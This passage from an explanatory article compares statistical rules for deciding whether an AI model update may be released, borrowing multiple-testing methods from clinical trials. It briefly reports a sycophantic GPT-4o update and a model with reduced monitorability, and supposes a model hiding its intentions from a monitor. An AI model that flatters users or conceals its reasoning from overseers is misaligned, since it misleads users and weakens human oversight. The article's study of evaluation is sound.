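The argument works wherever the first bad behavior falls in the order and however the results are correlated, so the developer doesn't have to know which behavior it is. *Sequential Rejection Principle* (2012) gives the general version, in which each step only has to limit errors in cases where all the earlier certificates were correct. Zhang and colleagues apply the fixed-order proof to a list of candidates instead of a list of behaviors.

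The proof fails if the developer chooses the order after seeing the results. Sorting the behaviors from best result to worst would put any that passed by chance first, and a candidate exactly at the margin on all 30 would again get a false certificate about 79% of the time.

A developer can also use a fixed order within a single behavior. According to the FDA, a trial with one outcome can test whether a drug is not too much worse than another and then whether it is better, without a correction. In the running example, an estimated change below +0.84 points shows that the candidate is not too much worse, and one below −1.16 points shows that it is better. With a second behavior, the developer can continue in two ways after the first pass, so they have to put all the tests in one order or split the 5% between them.

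### What the order changes

Under the all-must-pass rule, a candidate passes only if all 30 behaviors pass, whatever the testing order. An unchanged candidate therefore still passes about 2% of the time, and the limit on false releases is still 5%.

The order matters for the other 98%. An unchanged candidate passes each test 88% of the time, so the average number of behaviors it passes before its first failure is:

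0.88 + 0.88² + … + 0.88³⁰ ≈ 7

The developer can certify those 7 and can stop testing after about 8 behaviors on average. That takes about 16,500 prompts instead of 60,000.

Starting with the behaviors most likely to fail saves the most tests on average. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of passing one behavior and a 99% chance of passing each of the other 29. Testing the doubtful behavior first takes about 14 tests on average, while testing it last takes about 26. But this order may put a minor behavior at the top and leave the important ones uncertified. Stopping at the first failure also leaves the developer with only one known failure, when repairing the candidate may require knowing all of them.

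A fixed order isn't always the best way to certify behaviors, either. The Bonferroni correction, which tests all 30 at 0.17%, certifies each unchanged behavior 46% of the time wherever it stands:

| Position in the order | Certified by a fixed order | Certified with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 88% | 46% |
| 5th | 53% | 46% |
| 10th | 28% | 46% |
| 20th | 8% | 46% |
| 30th | 2% | 46% |

With 2,000 prompts per behavior, the fixed order does better for the first six behaviors and worse for the rest. Bonferroni certifies about 14 behaviors on average, twice as many as the fixed order. With 4,240 prompts per behavior, the fixed order certifies 27 and Bonferroni 26.

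The Hochberg procedure, which the FDA's guidance also describes, does not require ordering the behaviors in advance. It starts with the largest p-value. If that is below 5%, all 30 behaviors pass, as under the all-must-pass rule. Otherwise the developer compares the second-largest p-value with 5% / 2 and, if it is small enough, certifies every behavior except the one with the largest p-value. If it is not, the developer compares the third-largest with 5% / 3, and so on. An unchanged candidate would get certificates for more than half of the 30 behaviors on average if the estimates are independent. The procedure's error limit can fail when results are negatively correlated, while the all-must-pass rule and the fixed order work with any correlation.

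### The PLATO trial

Drug trials often rank their outcomes. *What usage and what hierarchical order for secondary endpoints?* (Laporte, Diviné and Girault, 2024) describes PLATO as the first major trial to do so. PLATO compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The main outcome combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. Ticagrelor had to do significantly better on this outcome both among all patients and among those due for a procedure to open their arteries. If it did, the researchers would test the other outcomes in a fixed order.

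Ticagrelor passed on the main outcome and the next four. The sequence ended at stroke, which affected 1.5% of ticagrelor patients and 1.3% of clopidogrel patients (p = 0.22). The next outcome was death from any cause, which occurred in 4.5% of ticagrelor patients and 5.9% of clopidogrel patients (p < 0.001). Under the trial's plan, the researchers could describe this result but not claim it as proved. They continued testing anyway, and the publication highlighted the reduction in deaths.

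Laporte and colleagues say that, in hindsight, testing stroke early was risky. Strokes were rarer than the other outcomes, so the test had little power. The outcome also combined strokes caused by clots, which such drugs prevent, with strokes caused by bleeding, which they can make more likely. Laporte and colleagues advise calculating the sample size for every outcome before choosing the order, and placing rarer outcomes later even if they matter more.

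Testing the most important behaviors first is awkward for an AI developer. Suppose the developer starts with help with weapons, using a 1-point margin and 2,000 prompts. An unchanged candidate passes that test only 41% of the time, and because testing stops at the first failure, the developer would usually certify nothing. A better remedy is to use more prompts for the behaviors at the top of the list, which is easier than recruiting more patients for a clinical trial.

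### A first tier that blocks

Testing the most important behaviors first can change the verdict if only those behaviors have to pass. Suppose the developer puts five behaviors in a first tier that can block a release, and uses the other 25 only to inform the decision. An unchanged candidate passes all five tests 0.88⁵ = 53% of the time, compared with 2% for all 30. With about 2,900 prompts for each of the five, its chance of passing all five rises to at least 80%.

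But the 5% limit on false releases now covers only those five behaviors. A candidate that is 10 points worse on one of the others passes as often as one that has not changed, unless somebody intervenes. If the true changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 44% of released updates would be worse by more than the 2-point margin on at least one of the other 25 behaviors.

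OpenAI's releases have worked somewhat like this. Its alignment evaluations can block wide use inside the company, while the self-harm test for the August 2026 update informed the decision without blocking it. Schultzberg and colleagues sort Spotify's metrics by role rather than by rank, and any of them can block a change.

A developer can keep some protection in the lower tier by giving it a wider margin. If the other 25 behaviors must pass a non-inferiority test with a 4-point margin, an unchanged candidate passes all 25 about 99.9% of the time, so its chance of release stays at 53%. The chance of releasing a candidate that is 4 or more points worse on any of them is then at most 5%. With a 3-point margin, an unchanged candidate's chance of release falls to 47%. Every behavior must still pass, but the 4-point margin barely lowers the chance of release, so this rule seems better than a tier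 that can't block anything.

### Claims about the lower tiers

A developer may also want to certify behaviors in the lower tier, for example to tell customers about them. *Gatekeeping* allows this by testing groups of behaviors in order. In *serial gatekeeping*, which Westfall and Krishen described in 2001, every behavior in the first group must pass before the developer tests the next group.

In the example, the developer tests the first five behaviors at 5% each. If all five pass, the developer tests the other 25 at 0.2% each, using a Bonferroni correction to divide another 5% among them. If any of the first five has truly regressed beyond its margin, the developer can make a false claim only if that behavior passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. If none has, the correction keeps the chance of a false claim within 5%. At 0.2%, an unchanged behavior passes 48% of the time, so if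 the other 25 are unchanged, a released candidate would get certificates for about 12 of them.

Some statisticians would accept more errors in the lower tiers. Robertson, Wason and Bretz (2020), in *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates*, discuss limiting the probability of at least *k* false claims instead of the probability of any. If the developer can tolerate one false certificate and sets *k* at 2, each of the 25 tests can run at the 0.4% level, and an unchanged behavior then passes 57% of the time. Another option is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of claims that are false. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, the protocol for a trial with athletes, tests four outcomes about anxiety and confidence in a fixed order at the full 5%, and then five supporting questionnaires with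 a false discovery rate of 5%.

Robertson and colleagues also describe a proposal by Westfall and Bretz to test without correction for serious side effects already known to come from the treatment, because missing a real harm is worse than raising a false alarm. A developer could similarly run uncorrected tests for harm on the most dangerous behaviors, in addition to the non-inferiority tests.

In *parallel gatekeeping*, which Dmitrienko, Offen and Westfall introduced in 2003, testing continues to the next group if at least one test in the first group passes. The FDA's 2017 draft guidance gives an example with two main outcomes tested at 4% and 1%. Only the first passes, which leaves 4% for the next group of three outcomes. One of those has a p-value of 0.045 and fails, though it would have passed if both main outcomes had. This method suits claims of improvement, where any success is welcome,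 but not a blocking tier, where a single failure should stop the update.

The *fallback procedure*, which Wiens proposed in 2003, keeps a fixed order but reserves part of the 5% for later tests. The FDA's example is a heart trial that tests exercise capacity at 4% and reserves 1% for deaths. If exercise capacity passes, the trial adds its 4% to the reserve and tests deaths at the full 5%. If exercise capacity fails, the trial still tests deaths at 1%. With a reserve of only 0.1%, the PLATO researchers could have claimed the reduction in deaths. Reserving part of the 5% makes the first test slightly harder to pass. In the running example, an unchanged behavior passes 86% of the time at the 4% level, compared with 88% at 5%.

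### A graph with three behaviors

Bretz and colleagues generalized these methods in 2009. The developer draws each behavior as a point and gives it a share of the 5%. If a behavior passes, its share moves along arrows to other behaviors, and each arrow's weight is the fraction it carries. A fixed order is a graph in which the first behavior has the whole 5% and each arrow carries all of it to the next behavior. *Evaluation of patient‐reported outcome measures for on‐demand treatment of hereditary angioedema attacks* describes a trial plan with arrows in both directions between two doses of the drug sebetralstat. The trial tests each dose's outcomes in sequence at 2.5%, and if every outcome passes for one dose, it can retest the other dose's failures at 5%.

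For a small example, take three behaviors from the running example:

- Help with weapons starts with 4%. If it passes, half of its share goes to sycophancy and half to invented facts.
- Sycophancy starts with 1%. If it passes, its share goes to invented facts.
- Invented facts starts with nothing. If it passes, its share goes to sycophancy.

The candidate's estimated regressions are 0.67, 0.90 and 0.40 points, which correspond to p-values of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.012. The developer then works through the graph:

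| Step | Weapons (p = 0.03) | Sycophancy (p = 0.06) | Invented facts (p = 0.012) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 0% | Weapons passes |
| 2 | Certified | 1% + 2% = 3% | 0% + 2% = 2% | Invented facts passes |
| 3 | Certified | 3% + 2% = 5% | Certified | Sycophancy fails |

The developer certifies two of the three behaviors. Testing weapons, sycophancy and invented facts in that fixed order would certify only weapons, because testing stops when sycophancy fails. Bonferroni, which tests each behavior at 1.67%, would certify only invented facts. The all-must-pass rule blocks the candidate in every case, since sycophancy has a p-value above 5%.

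The graph can also do worse than a fixed order. If the p-value for weapons had been 0.045, weapons would have failed at 4% and sycophancy at 1%, and invented facts would have had no share to use. The developer would have certified nothing, while the fixed order would have certified weapons.

The error limit holds because the shares never add up to more than 5%. Passes by other behaviors can only increase a share, so before any truly bad behavior passes, the bad behaviors' shares are largest once every behavior truly within its margin has passed and handed on its share. Even then, those shares total at most 5%. The chance of a first false certificate, and so of any false certificate, is therefore at most 5%.

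Methods that work in steps also don't readily produce adjusted confidence intervals. The Holm procedure, a stepwise version of Bonferroni, can even produce infinitely wide ones. Schultzberg and colleagues chose Bonferroni for Spotify partly because its intervals are easier to explain to the people who run the experiments. A developer who wants to publish a bound for every behavior has the same reason to prefer Bonferroni.

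### Who sets the order

*The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* calls hierarchical testing incoherent, because the same result can count as significant in one order and not in another. It also objects to collecting data on outcomes that can't be tested once an earlier one fails. The FDA's 2017 draft gives an example with p-values of 0.045, 0.016 and 0.065 for outcomes A, B and C. The trial fails completely if the outcomes are tested in the order C, B, A, but A and B both succeed if the order is B, A, C.

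The objection is fair for certificates, but not for a release that requires passing every test, because the order of testing doesn't affect that decision. The developer can also run all 30 tests after an early failure and report the later results descriptively, as PLATO's plan allowed. Any method that controls errors across several claims makes each claim depend on something besides its own data, which for Bonferroni is the number of other tests.

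A developer could also choose the order to suit the candidate. The 5% limit on false claims would still hold as long as the developer fixed the order before the release test, even if earlier tests had shown where the candidate was weak. But under a tiered rule, the order can greatly change the candidate's chance of release. Suppose a candidate is 3 points worse on sycophancy and unchanged on everything else. It has less than a 0.1% chance of release if sycophancy is one of the five blocking behaviors, and a 53% chance if sycophancy is in a lower tier that can't block.

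More flexible methods give researchers more testing plans to choose from, and the choice can change which claims the data support. Wang and Ting (2014), in *An Application of Graphical Approach to Construct Multiple Testing Procedures*, invented six p-values for a trial of two doses of a drug. Standard gatekeeping supported three claims, all about the high dose. A graph that passed unused shares of the significance level from the high dose to the low dose also supported three, but it replaced a claim that the high dose was better than the existing drug with a claim that the low dose was no worse. Another graph supported five. Each graph can be valid if the researchers choose it in advance, so they need some other reason to prefer one.

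The best defense against choosing tiers to favor a particular model is to set them once, according to how much harm each behavior can cause, and use them for every candidate. The developer can still change the tiers, but only for candidates whose training has not started. Otherwise, a team that knows its model is weak on sycophancy could move sycophancy to a lower tier.

Even an honest ranking can be wrong, because the worst regression may come in a behavior that nobody considered important. If OpenAI had tested its April 2025 update for sycophancy, it might well have ranked that test below the ones for dangerous content, in a tier where a failure would not have stopped the update. A wide blocking margin for the lower tiers would catch a large regression, though it could still miss one of 2 or 3 points. After an incident, the developer can move the behavior to a higher tier, as OpenAI did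 with hallucination and deception.

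## Can gains on some behaviors pay for losses on others?

Putting behaviors into tiers changes which failures can block an update, but it still doesn't let a gain on one behavior make up for a loss on another. Other release rules do, some of them by accident. To see how much they allow, we can apply each rule to three updates in the running example, which has 30 behaviors, 2,000 prompts per behavior, a 2-point margin and independent estimates.

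- The *unchanged* update leaves every behavior as it was.
- The *improved* update is truly 1 point better on all 30 behaviors.
- The *lopsided* update is truly 9 points worse on one behavior, say sycophancy, and half a point better on each of the other 29.

The all-must-pass rule releases the unchanged update 2% of the time and the improved one 87% of the time. It almost never releases the lopsided one, because that would require a true 9-point regression to measure as less than 0.84 points.

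### One score for everything

Companies that run online experiments often settle conflicting results with an *overall evaluation criterion*, a single number that decides whether a change is good. It can be one metric that stands in for the rest, or a weighted sum of several. For model updates, a *composite score* is the weighted sum of the changes on all the behaviors. Its null hypothesis is that this sum has not improved. If the weights w₁ to w₃₀ add up to 1, the developer releases the candidate if:

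w₁ × estimate₁ + … + w₃₀ × estimate₃₀ + 1.645 × (standard error of the sum) < 0

If an update's weighted sum is no better than the incumbent's, the rule has at most a 5% chance of releasing it. The rule gives no such guarantee for individual behaviors.

With equal weights, the sum is the average change. Its standard error is 0.71 / √30, or 0.13 points, because chance errors on different behaviors partly cancel. The lopsided update improves the average by (29 × 0.5 − 9) / 30, or 0.18 points, and the composite rule releases it 41% of the time. With 10,000 prompts per behavior, the release rate rises to 94%. More data makes release more likely because the average has improved, so releasing the update is correct by the composite's standard.

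The unchanged update passes only 5% of the time because there is no improvement to detect. A developer who accepts harmless updates could instead require evidence that the average is less than half a point worse. The unchanged update then passes 99% of the time, and the lopsided one more than 99.9%.

A composite is attractive because it needs little data. Showing with 80% power that the average has worsened by less than 2 points takes about 1,550 prompts in total, or 52 per behavior, while the all-must-pass rule needs 127,000 in total. Composites are also good at detecting small improvements spread over many behaviors. If an update is half a point better on every behavior, the composite rule detects the improvement 99% of the time, while the update passes the all-must-pass rule 41% of the time.

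### What the weights commit a developer to

When behavior scores are averaged, the weights determine how much improvement on one behavior offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a one-point drop in flattery offsets a one-point rise in help with weapons, a trade that few developers would explicitly accept.

Giving a behavior more weight makes a loss on it harder to offset, but still possible. In the lopsided update, the 29 gains add up to 14.5 points, so they outweigh the 9-point loss unless sycophancy counts at least 1.6 times as much as each other behavior. If it counted 10 times as much, the other 29 would have to improve by an average of 3.1 points to offset the loss. The weights also protect only the behaviors that the developer worried about in advance. If help with weapons has a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1, the lopsided update still looks like an improvement.

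The choice of metrics works as a second set of weights. A developer with one metric for sycophancy and ten overlapping metrics for helpfulness has given helpfulness ten times the weight. A weighted sum of rates also counts a rise from 0% to 1% the same as a rise from 40% to 41%, although the first may mean that the model has started doing something it never did before. Zhang and colleagues point out that metrics on different scales need a common unit before they can be added.

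Schultzberg and colleagues write that designing a good criterion usually takes prolonged research and strong agreement within the company, and that a large company with several lines of business may need more than one. They add that experimenters can find it hard to understand a result that comes from a complicated function of many outcomes, and that in practice such a criterion often leaves out the metrics used only to detect harm.

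The argument for a composite score is that every release decision involves trade-offs, and a composite at least makes them explicit as weights. The all-must-pass rule also makes trade-offs, and they are odd. With a 2-point margin, a regression of 1.9 points doesn't count against the update, but one of 2.1 points blocks release no matter how much other behaviors improve. A weighted sum is more sensible if a developer can say how much harm each behavior does per occurrence and the harms are additive. Those conditions are plausible for formatting errors and wordy answers, but much less so for help with weapons, where a few occurrences could matter more than everything else on the list.

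### Pooled tests from medicine

Medical statisticians have their own composites. In *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984), Peter O'Brien compared five ways of testing whether one treatment is better than another across several outcomes. Tamhane and Dmitrienko (2010), in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, explain how O'Brien's pooled tests work. Each outcome gets a score, t, which is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. The simplest pooled test adds up the scores and divides by the square root of the sum of all the entries in their correlation matrix, R:

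t(pooled) = (t₁ + … + t_K) / √(sum of the entries of R)

In an osteoarthritis trial with 178 patients, the drug's test statistics were 1.67 for pain and 2.18 for physical function, and the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.36. The pooled statistic was 3.85 / √2.72, or 2.33, with a one-sided p-value of 0.011, so the drug passed at the 2.5% level. But the p-value for pain alone was 0.049, which fails at that level. The pooled test found an overall benefit even though the trial had not shown that the drug relieved pain.

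In the running example, every behavior has the same standard error, so the pooled test is the same as testing the average, and the lopsided update passes 41% of the time. If the standard errors differ, the pooled test weights each behavior by the inverse of its standard error. Quadrupling the prompts for formatting would then double its weight, even though formatting is no more important than before.

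O'Brien's null hypothesis is that the treatment changes no outcome, and the alternative is that it improves some and harms none. The lopsided update fits neither description, so the 5% error limit doesn't apply to it. This problem matters less in the trials these tests suit best, where the outcomes all measure one underlying disease. A multiple sclerosis trial, for example, combined five clinical measures, including disability, walking and relapses. A drug that slows the disease should improve most of them together, and Tamhane and Dmitrienko say that treatments seldom have substantially different effects on different outcomes. Model updates can have more uneven effects. The GPT-4o update, for example, pleased users in the A/B test but made the model more sycophantic.

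O'Brien's other pooled test accounts for overlapping metrics by giving less weight to outcomes that are highly correlated with the rest. Its weights can become negative. Suppose a developer grades the same answers for three behaviors, A, B and C. The estimate for A has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, and the estimates for B and C have a correlation of 0.4. The weights are then in the ratio −1 to 1 to 1, so getting worse on A raises the pooled score. A candidate that looks worse on A, B and C by 3, 0.5 and 0.5 standard errors gets a pooled score of +2.6 and passes as an improvement. Tamhane and Dmitrienko recommend the simpler test because the weighted one can have negative weights and is not reliably more powerful.

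### Joint tests that look for any difference

*Hotelling's T-squared* tests all the behaviors at once without choosing weights. Its null hypothesis is that every true difference is exactly zero. When the estimates are independent, the statistic is just the sum of the squared scores:

T² = (estimate₁ / SE₁)² + … + (estimate₃₀ / SE₃₀)²

When the estimates are correlated, the formula also uses their covariances. If the update changes no behavior, T² averages about 30 and exceeds 43.8 only 5% of the time, so a value above 43.8 is evidence that at least one behavior has changed.

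Squaring removes the sign, so an update that is 1 point worse on all 30 behaviors has the same average T² as the improved update, 90, and also exceeds the threshold 99.9% of the time. A significant result therefore shows that the models differ, but not which one is better.

A developer could instead release an update if T² finds no difference. This has the same flaw as the no-detected-harm rule, because a small enough test will find no difference even when the update is worse. It also blocks the improved update 99.9% of the time, because T² detects improvements as well as regressions. And T² is poor at detecting harm to a single behavior. If an update is 2.5 points worse on sycophancy and unchanged elsewhere, T² misses the change 58% of the time, while an uncorrected test of sycophancy alone misses it 3% of the time. T² misses it more often because it includes the chance errors of the 29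 unchanged behaviors.

Follmann proposed a simple fix in 1996. The treatment succeeds if T² is significant at twice the usual level and the average change is favorable. This accounts for the direction of the average, but the lopsided update passes 92% of the time. The 9-point regression easily makes T² significant, and the update then passes because its average change is favorable.

Some joint tests designed specifically to detect improvement also behave badly. According to Tamhane and Dmitrienko, tests based on the likelihood ratio can favor a treatment that looks worse on every outcome. Perlman and Wu traced this to a null hypothesis that leaves out most of the ways a treatment can be harmful. Cohen and Sackrowitz proposed a test in 1998 to avoid such results, but with two outcomes it can still accept a treatment that does very badly on one if the treatment does very well on the other.

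Joint tests are useful for checking whether a model has changed at all, for instance when a company rents a model from a supplier who may have replaced it without notice.

### Allowing a few failures

A developer who finds the all-must-pass rule too strict may prefer to release the candidate if at most three of the 30 behaviors fail. This raises the unchanged update's chance of release from 2% to 52%.

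The strongest conclusion the rule can support is that no more than three behaviors have regressed beyond the margin, so the null hypothesis is that at least four have. The rule can't establish that every behavior is within its margin, because it accepts candidates that have visibly failed on some.

To see how often that claim is wrong, pick any four behaviors that are truly beyond their margins. If the candidate is released, at most three of its tests failed, so at least one of those four must have passed by luck. Each passes by luck at most 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them does can be as high as the sum:

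P(false claim) ≤ 4 × 0.05 = 0.20

If the four results are independent and the other 26 behaviors have improved greatly, the chance of wrongly approving the update is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. To keep that chance within 5%, the developer has to run each test at 5% / 4, or 1.25%. In general, allowing r failures means testing each behavior at α/(r + 1).

The multiple-testing correction is needed again because the candidate now has several chances to pass by luck. With r = 0, the formula gives the uncorrected all-must-pass rule. With r = 29, a single pass is enough, and the formula gives the full Bonferroni correction, α/30. Values of r in between give a partial correction.

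At the 1.25% level, an unchanged behavior passes 72% of the time instead of 88%, and the unchanged update passes 1.7% of the time. That is slightly less often than under the all-must-pass rule, and a pass supports a weaker claim. With more data, allowing some failures is worthwhile. At 3,000 prompts per behavior, the unchanged update passes 57% of the time with three failures allowed at the corrected level, compared with 35% under the all-must-pass rule. At 4,240 prompts, it passes 99% of the time, compared with 82%.

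A developer who would rather accept the 20% limit can do better by requiring every test to pass at the 20% level. This rule releases the unchanged update 49% of the time, nearly as often as the uncorrected rule that allows three failures, and it supports a claim about all 30 behaviors.

Counting failures also ignores their size. The lopsided update has only one behavior beyond its margin, so the corrected rule releases it 45% of the time, and releasing it doesn't count as an error. The rule would release it just as often if sycophancy were 50 points worse. The unchanged update, which harms nothing, passes 1.7% of the time because it lacks the small gains that help the lopsided update pass its other tests.

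### Canary scores at Netflix and Google

Software companies already use rules like this. In *canary analysis*, a company sends a small share of its traffic to a new version of a program and compares measurements such as errors and delays with those of the old version. Netflix built a system to automate the comparison, which became the open-source tool Kayenta. Google's *Introducing Kayenta* describes the tool as a joint project of the two companies.

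Kayenta, which works with the software-release platform Spinnaker, runs a statistical test on each metric. A group's score is the share of its metrics that pass, so 9 passes out of 10 give 90%, according to *How canary judgment works* in Spinnaker's documentation. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a threshold of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result. With 30 equally weighted metrics in one group, a version with one failure would pass, and one with two to seven failures would be marginal.

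The test on each metric looks for a significant difference, as in the no-detected-harm rule, so allowing some failures mainly offsets false alarms. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged version would set off at least one alarm 79% of the time and two or more 45% of the time. Allowing some failures is reasonable for a canary, since few users see the new version and the company can withdraw it quickly, but it would be a poor way to certify that a model is safe to release.

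The lopsided update would score 97 and pass if only sycophancy failed. To prevent this, Kayenta lets an engineer mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough significant change in that metric sets the whole score to zero, according to Spinnaker. The engineer still has to know in advance which metrics to mark.

### No worse on any, and better on at least one

The all-must-pass rule can also be too lenient. With 10,000 prompts per behavior, an update that is truly half a point worse on all 30 behaviors passes 97% of the time, because every regression is well inside the 2-point margin. Zhang and colleagues note that a certified candidate can be worse on average. If an update is meant to improve something, the developer can also ask for evidence of the improvement.

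The combined rule releases a candidate if every behavior passes its non-inferiority test and at least one is significantly better. The null hypothesis is the union of two hypotheses, that some behavior is worse by the margin or more, or that none has improved. As in Spotify's rule, the non-inferiority tests each run at the full 5%, and only the tests for improvement need a correction, to 5% / 30 each. In the running example, every estimate must be below +0.84 points and at least one must be below −2.08.

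The lopsided update almost never passes, because its gains don't count toward the sycophancy test. The improved update passes 75% of the time, down from 87%. The unchanged update passes 0.1% of the time, which is appropriate because the rule requires an improvement.

Tamhane and Logan published a rule of this form in 2004. Tamhane and Dmitrienko illustrate it with an Alzheimer's trial of 328 patients that measured a cognitive test and a clinician's overall impression. To succeed, the drug needed a score of at least 1.97 for non-inferiority on both outcomes and at least 2.25 for superiority on one. It succeeded, with scores of 3.43 and 2.47 for non-inferiority and 2.45 and 1.65 for superiority. It would have failed a rule that required superiority on both, because 1.65 is below the 1.97 cutoff. Like the all-must-pass rule, this rule is monotone.

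Tamhane and Logan also offered a more powerful version, which lowers the threshold for superiority once the candidate has passed the non-inferiority tests. Röhmel, Gerlinger and colleagues (2006), in *On Testing Simultaneously Non‐inferiority in Two Multiple Primary Endpoints*, objected that the evidence for an improvement then depends on the non-inferiority margins, which were chosen for a different question. They proposed that a drug must show, in order and at the same significance level, non-inferiority on both outcomes, superiority in a test of the two together, and superiority on at least one of them separately. Logan and Tamhane replied in 2008 that passing a stricter margin is some evidence that the drug is better.

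The objection is fair for a developer. Two teams with the same results on sycophancy could disagree about whether it improved only because they tolerated different regressions. The simple version, which tests non-inferiority at 5% and improvement at 5% / 30, avoids this but loses some power.

*A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests both claims at one shared level, chosen to limit the whole procedure's error rate to 5%. In the simulated settings, the procedure had more power than earlier methods. The shared level again depends on the margins. For two independent outcomes and a large trial, it is 2.5% if the gap between the two margins is zero, 4.6% if the gap is one standard error, and 2.5% if the gap is five standard errors.

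Their method suits a trial with two outcomes better than a panel of 30 behaviors. Their formula caps the shared significance level at 5% divided by one less than the number of outcomes, which is 0.17% for 30 behaviors. The non-inferiority tests then run at that level too, although the proof for the all-must-pass rule shows that they could run at 5%. The improved update would then pass about 5% of the time instead of 75%.

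A more useful refinement is to name the behaviors that the update is meant to improve. The first of two decision rules in Schultzberg and colleagues' paper does this by separating success metrics from guardrails. Suppose an update improves two behaviors by 1 point each and the developer uses 4,240 prompts per behavior. If the developer named those two in advance, it tests each for improvement at the 2.5% level and finds at least one significant improvement 79% of the time. If any of the 30 behaviors could count, it tests each at the 0.17% level, and the chance is 37%.

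That rule doesn't require success metrics to be guardrails, though, so a change could improve one success metric, worsen another, and still ship. Spotify's deterioration tests would catch a large decline but could miss a moderate one. A developer can close this gap by making every behavior a guardrail, including those the update is meant to improve, as Tamhane and Logan do.

### A hard limit with a score inside it

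Hybrid rules let gains offset small losses but not large ones. For example, a developer might require a candidate to be less than 4 points worse on each of 30 behaviors and less than half a point worse on average. Each of these 31 requirements gets its own non-inferiority test, and because the candidate must pass them all, each test can run at the full 5% level. If an update is at least 4 points worse on any behavior, or at least half a point worse on average, the chance of releasing it is at most 5%.

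The unchanged update passes 99% of the time and the lopsided one practically never. The drawback is that a loss between the old margin and the new limit can now pass. For example, an update that is 2.5 points worse on sycophancy and unchanged elsewhere passes 65% of the time. The limit in a hybrid should therefore be the point beyond which no gain would justify the loss, and the developer should be able to explain that choice. If no gain could justify 2.5 points more sycophancy, 4 points is the wrong limit for sycophancy, regardless of its effect on the pass rate.

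Weighting the average is less risky here than in a pure composite, because a badly chosen weight can do only limited damage. A developer who wants proof of improvement can instead require the weighted sum to be significantly better, and an update that changes nothing will then pass about 5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues use the same structure to choose among versions of an update. They look for the version with the best weighted score among those that keep every slice within its tolerance. In an artificial example with eight slices, the full update is 6 points worse on one slice and 14 points better on the other seven, an average gain of 11.5 points. The tolerance is 1 point, so the full update fails. Blending a sixth of the change into the old model meets the limit but reduces the average gain to 1.9 points.

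The update also has two separate parts, only one of which causes the harm. Applying 37.5% of the harmful part and all of the other meets the same limit and keeps a gain of 6.7 points. In simulations that used 2,048 prompts per slice to choose a blend and another 2,048 to test it, searching over both parts gave an average released gain of 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 points for uniform blends. None of the 4,000 trials released a blend that exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues built the example so that the parts would separate this way, and they say it isn't evidence that real networks divide so neatly. The example does show that a hard limit can do more than block an update, because a developer who can't offset a large loss with gains elsewhere has a reason to look for a version that keeps the gains without the loss.

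### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a trade of this kind in September 2026. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on most safety measures but worse on *monitorability*, which is how easily a monitor can spot misbehavior by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI released the model and added monitoring of its tool use. The technology news site The Stack quoted OpenAI's commitment not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's good behavior carries over to new situations. The commitment includes no number for the limit.

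An all-must-pass rule that included monitorability would have blocked the release if the decline was larger than the margin. Under a composite score, the decision would have depended on the weights. OpenAI's approach is closest to a hybrid, in which gains can offset a loss up to a limit, but a limit can't block a release until somebody sets a number for it.

OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one, so it is reasonable to argue that a better-behaved model may be safer overall even if it is harder to watch. But monitorability is awkward to trade for other gains, because it affects how far the other results can be trusted. If a model can hide its intentions from a monitor, good scores on the other tests are weaker evidence of good behavior. OpenAI makes a related point in the model's system card, writing that an absence of observed failures does not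 establish reliability and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account. A weighted sum ignores this problem because it treats each score as equally believable regardless of the others. Giving monitorability its own hard limit would at least prevent other gains from offsetting its loss.

### The rules side by side

The pass rates below are for the three updates in the running example, with 2,000 prompts per behavior and independent estimates. The unchanged update should pass often under a rule that only requires no harm, and rarely under a rule that requires an improvement.

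| Rule | Limits to 5% the chance of releasing an update that is | Unchanged | Improved | Lopsided | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | 2 or more points worse on any behavior | 2% | 87% | <0.1% | Small losses on every behavior |
| Average is better | No better on average | 5% | >99.9% | 41% | A large loss on one behavior |
| Average is less than 0.5 points worse | 0.5 or more points worse on average | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% | A large loss on one behavior |
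| Hotelling's test finds no difference | No such limit | 95% | 0.1% | <0.1% | A moderate loss on one behavior |
| At most 3 failures, tests at 5% | No such limit (20% for 4 or more behaviors beyond the margin) | 52% | >99.9% | 95% | The size of up to 3 losses |
| At most 3 failures, tests at 1.25% | Beyond the margin on 4 or more behaviors | 2% | 99.5% | 45% | The size of up to 3 losses |
| All must pass and at least one is better | Beyond the margin on any behavior, or better on none | 0.1% | 75% | <0.1% | Small losses on all behaviors but one |
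| 4-point limit, and average less than 0.5 points worse | 4 or more points worse on any behavior, or 0.5 or more on average | 99% | >99.9% | <0.1% | Losses of 2 to 4 points on a few behaviors |

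## What if many candidates are tried, or updates follow one another?

The error rates of all these rules assume that the developer tests one candidate, once. In practice, a training run produces many saved versions of a model, a team whose candidate fails will want to try again, and a new update follows every month or two. Extra attempts give harmful models more chances to pass. A long series of updates can also make a model much worse even if every test result is correct.

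### Picking one candidate out of many

The all-must-pass rule needs no correction for testing 30 behaviors because a candidate has to pass every test. But if the developer has 20 candidates and will release any one that passes, only one regressed candidate has to pass by chance for a regression to be released.

Suppose each candidate is barely beyond the margin on one behavior and far better on all the others, so it passes 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of J candidates passes is 1 − 0.95ᴶ, or 23% for five candidates and 64% for 20.

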